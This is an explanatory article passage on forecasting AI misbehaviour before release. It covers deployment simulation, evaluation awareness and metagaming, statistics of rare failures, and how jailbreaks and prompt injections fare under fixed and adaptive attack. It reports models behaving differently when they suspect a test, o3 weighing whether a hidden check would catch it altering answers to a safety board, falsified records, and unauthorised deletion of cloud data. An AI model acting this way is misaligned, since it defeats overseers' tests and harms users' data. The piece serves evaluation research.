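The simulation had improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2-fold for unsafe content and 1.5-fold for deceptive behaviour. This replay tested the simulation's realism, but it does not show whether the forecasts for Sol came true.

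OpenAI has some outcome data for coding agents. Their sessions are harder to replay because they can involve hundreds of actions that depend on files and network services. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the results of those actions. They then asked a separate judging model to pick the real session from a pair. In their first version, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when they gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past results and read-only network access.

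For GPT-5.6 Sol, this kind of simulation predicted an increase in actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model. Some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of Sol, so the forecast was not based entirely on older models.

The method is still in use. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra had about half as many serious flags as Sol.

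### Models that recognise a test

Difficult prompts may also give misleading results because a model can notice that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose two models both misbehave in 10% of cases they think are real and 2% of cases they suspect are tests. If the first recognises 80% of test prompts and the second recognises 10%, the first will misbehave on 3.6% of the test and the second on 9.2%. The first looks much safer, although both would misbehave in 10% of cases with users they never suspect of testing them.

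Williams and colleagues measured awareness of being tested in three ways, all using GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for metagaming, or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor its behaviour.

| Source of conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
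|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The first column shows only that the model can recognise a test when asked. GPT-5.2 identified every SWE-bench task, but while working on alignment tests it never mentioned that they were tests. Most tests were recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

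The 26.80% figure also depends heavily on a single scenario. About 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming samples came from a scenario about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 43.68%. In most of the other scenarios, the rate was below 5%, and often zero.

None of these figures is for Challenging Prompts. OpenAI says its tests drawn from real conversations don't have this problem, which is plausible because they contain real users' messages. Evaluation awareness therefore probably doesn't explain why the hardened set predicted ChatGPT's rates poorly. It is a greater concern for tests that researchers write or generate, including many adversarial ones.

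It is also hard to predict whether a model's awareness of being tested will raise or lower its score. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that an earlier model, o3, mentioned alignment tests in 2% of test samples at the start of one stage of training and 20.6% at the end, yet it still misbehaved often in many of the tests. A model may correctly guess that it is being tested but misjudge what the testers want. In one scenario, o3 considered whether a hidden check would catch it changing its answers to a safety board.

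Models can also stop mentioning the test while still being aware of it. In a scenario about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by the time OpenAI released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned better behaviour or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about the test.

Models showed slightly less awareness of being tested in simulated conversations than in real ones. A reply in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this may be because tool errors make models suspicious and are less common in simple simulations.

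### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. People shared these conversations in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the results with the models' real failure rates.

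WildChat's predictions were off by an average of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons. The hardened set correctly predicted the direction of 59% of all 27 changes, although the two figures cover different categories and comparisons. Ordinary conversations from two or three years earlier do not seem to be a worse guide than recent ones chosen for difficulty.

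Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. For each of 18 categories, they ranked the models once by failure rate on WildChat and once by failure rate in ChatGPT. The average rank correlation was 0.57. This is better evidence that the forecasts are useful than a correlation across categories, which can be high just because some failures are rare in every model.

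In six categories related to using tools or carrying out longer tasks, the forecasts' errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations in which these failures could occur. Outsiders also can't see models' full private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deceptive behaviours only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

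Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four developers by having GPT-5.4 check the models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these eleven models (Kendall's tau = 0.93).

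Such close agreement between ordinary chats and an adversarial test is surprising. Everyday failures may indicate a tendency towards serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults such as invented facts or poorly judged refusals. If so, a general difference in quality between models could produce the same ranking on both measures, as with capability benchmarks.

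The grader may also have favoured OpenAI's models, since they share its training and policies. Replacing it with o3 reversed only five of 105 pairs, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. A grader from another developer would be a better check.

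## Rare failures and deliberate attackers

Hardened tests forecast ChatGPT's failure rates poorly, but OpenAI also uses difficult prompts to see how a model behaves in situations that hardly ever arise. Some failures are serious enough to matter even if they happen once in ten million conversations. A representative test would almost never include the situations that lead to them, so a test for these failures has to be unrepresentative. OpenAI doesn't expect deployment simulation to measure any behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

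### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a model fails in a random conversation with probability p. The chance that n random conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

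An evaluator who finds no failures in 100,000 random conversations can't rule out a failure rate of 3 per 100,000. At that rate, a billion conversations would include 30,000 failures. Ruling out a rate above one in ten million would take 30 million conversations without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the evaluator would notice any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for side effects before drawing conclusions when none were reported. If a grader catches only half of a model's failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

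### Selecting difficult cases and reweighting them

Choosing difficult cases can greatly reduce the testing needed to find rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested simulated humanoids that had learned to stay standing. From random starting poses, a typical one fell about once in 110,000 attempts. The researchers trained a neural network to predict which poses would cause a fall, using falls from earlier in the humanoids' training because the finished ones fell too rarely to provide examples. When they started from the poses the network rated riskiest, they found a fall in about 33 attempts. In a driving simulator, the same approach found a crash in about 5 attempts instead of 1,000.

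These searches prove that failures exist, but not how common they are. The selected poses led to one fall in 33 attempts, more than 3,000 times the rate for random poses. An evaluator can't calculate that gap without knowing how likely the test was to select each case.

With those probabilities, the evaluator can recover the ordinary rate through importance sampling, which gives each case a weight:

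estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over tested cases of wᵢ × cᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the system fails case i and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ is the probability of drawing the case in ordinary use, divided by the probability of drawing it in the test.

Suppose 10,000 of a million conversations look risky, and the model fails 1% of those and none of the others, for 100 failures in all. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would most likely contain no failures. An evaluator who tests 900 risky conversations and 100 ordinary ones should see about nine failures. Each risky conversation in the test represents about 11.1 in the full set, so the estimate is 9 × 11.1, or about 100 failures per million. Without this weighting, the failure rate would appear to be 0.9%, which is 90 times the true rate of 0.01%.

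The estimate is least certain for ordinary conversations because the test samples them at the lowest rate. Each one tested represents 9,900 others, so a single failure among those tested would raise the estimate from 100 per million to 10,000. If such failures exist but are rare, the test will usually miss them and the estimate will be too low. Reweighting also can't account for cases that had no chance of selection, such as the questions that adversarial filtering removes.

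Uesato and colleagues selected poses in proportion to their ordinary probability times the square root of their predicted risk. If two poses were equally common but one had 100 times the predicted risk, it was 10 times as likely to be tested. They needed 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000 to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. This 34-fold reduction is much smaller than the reduction for finding a single fall, because a good estimate has to cover all the ways of falling.

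The method also improved rankings. The researchers compared 50 versions of a humanoid from different points in its training. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so they could not be ranked against each other. Weighted sampling quickly identified the weaker versions and picked one that was over three times as reliable as random testing's choice. This form of hardening separates systems while keeping the connection to ordinary conditions, although "ordinary" here means the simulator's own mix of starting poses.

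Weighted sampling also works for language models, within limits. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) found that it beat random sampling on small models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest of these, methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero. Another method tended to overestimate, which may be preferable when missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

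A model's answers to the same question vary, so it can also fail rarely on a single question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open-weight models 313 forbidden requests. When each model gave only its most predictable answer, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Llama looked safer than Qwen until about 1,000 answers per request, when the order reversed. A ranking based on one answer per question may therefore not hold for users who ask the same question many times.

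To avoid collecting so many answers, the researchers sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's weights.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing:

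1. For each test query, measure the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, however small it is.
2. Convert each probability to a score, s = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line: log(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives a forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. On this scale, a straight line means that each further tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent again, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. An evaluator who tested 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures, but should expect the next 100,000 to include a query that causes a failure about one time in ten.

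The main experiment used 100,000 generated queries requesting dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological topics. To save computation, the researchers measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

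Across all settings they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than 3,000-fold on average. In a smaller test that sampled full answers and looked for a key term, the average error was only about 1.5-fold.

The forecasts were less useful for ranking models. The researchers used them to choose which of two models would generate more effective attack queries for a given budget. The choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. It was right 79% of the time when the true probabilities differed by more than 100-fold.

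The method assumes that the highest scores stay on the line well beyond the test set, and that the test set includes the kinds of query that will turn out to be riskiest. A kind that makes up one in 10,000 queries will be absent from a test of 1,000 queries about 90% of the time, but about ten examples will appear among 100,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts from WildChat labeled "toxic". They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the forecast covered only eight times as many prompts as the test set.

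Jones and colleagues, by contrast, underestimated the risk in only 34% of forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis suggests a reason. When the scores do follow a straight line, the standard way of fitting it tends to overestimate the risk, while missing some kinds of query lowers the forecast. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic from the same instruction, so their sets may have contained fewer unexpected kinds of query than real prompts do.

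Schwarzer and Niekum also fine-tuned models to make their risks easier to forecast. On the WildChat prompts, this cut the squared error of the forecasts to about a third. They caution that a model might learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer, the same problem that arises when developers train on any test.

Angell and colleagues had more success with a related forecast based on their own risk estimates. However, they randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests between the test and deployment sets, so the same requests appeared in both. This made the forecast much easier than predicting the effect of a new kind of request.

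### Attackers who choose the inputs

All these methods assume that queries arrive by some random process. That is reasonable for accidental failures, whose frequency depends on how often users happen to send a risky input. But deliberate attackers look for risky inputs and then send them as often as they like.

Suppose a model fails half the time on a pattern that occurs in one of every ten million conversations. In a billion ordinary conversations, the pattern will occur about 100 times and cause about 50 failures. A single attacker who finds it and uses it 1,000 times will cause about 500. The pattern has almost no weight in a sum of failure modes weighted by past traffic. The rule of three doesn't bound the attacker's failure rate either, because the attacker's messages are not a random sample.

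Attackers also care more about a model's weakest point than its average resistance. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 published attacks against ten models. On average, the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 9.1% against gpt-oss-120b, about a threefold difference. But the most effective single attack succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 82% against gpt-oss-120b, so someone willing to try all 30 and keep the best would find the two models almost equally easy to defeat.

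### Rankings under fixed and adaptive attack

A model can reach the top score on a fixed set of attacks while persistent attackers still succeed against it. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini to follow the more trusted source when instructions conflict, such as a software developer over text hidden in a web page. Its score on OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections rose from 0.44 to 1.00. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the model and let them revise their attempts after each failure.

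These testers defeated the trained model on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% for the original. Only 0.4% of their attempts succeeded, but they made an average of 52 per task. Their tasks differed from those in the fixed set, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the perfect score didn't mean that attackers would fail.

Adaptive tests can saturate in the opposite direction, with every defence failing. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), people competing for $20,000 in prizes beat all 40 challenges, which covered a range of models and defences. A test that records only whether anyone succeeds can't rank those defences, so an evaluator has to measure how often attackers succeed or how much effort they need.

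Some evidence suggests that systems rank similarly under fixed and adaptive attacks. The trained GPT-5 Mini beat the original under both, though with only two models the rankings would match by chance half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several defences on two small models. Its own defence had the lowest average attack success rate under both kinds of attack on both models. This is consistent with similar rankings, but the researchers were evaluating their own method.

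Old attacks may succeed too rarely on newer models to produce a useful ranking. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that safety training had largely blocked well-known fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded far more often. Newer versions were also not always more resistant. The measured success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5's next point release.

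The results of fixed tests and human testing differed more clearly when Guo and colleagues added a monitor, a second copy of the model that checks each response. The monitor did little for the trained model on fixed tests, but it reduced the share of tasks lost to human testers from 11.7% to 7.1%. That difference is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the monitor also slowed an automated attacker that learned from its own failures. A developer who relied on the fixed tests would probably have left the monitor out.

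These comparisons include too few systems to show how well the two rankings agree in general. A better test would run a dozen or more unrelated models on the same fixed set, then give attackers equal time and money to defeat each model on the same tasks.
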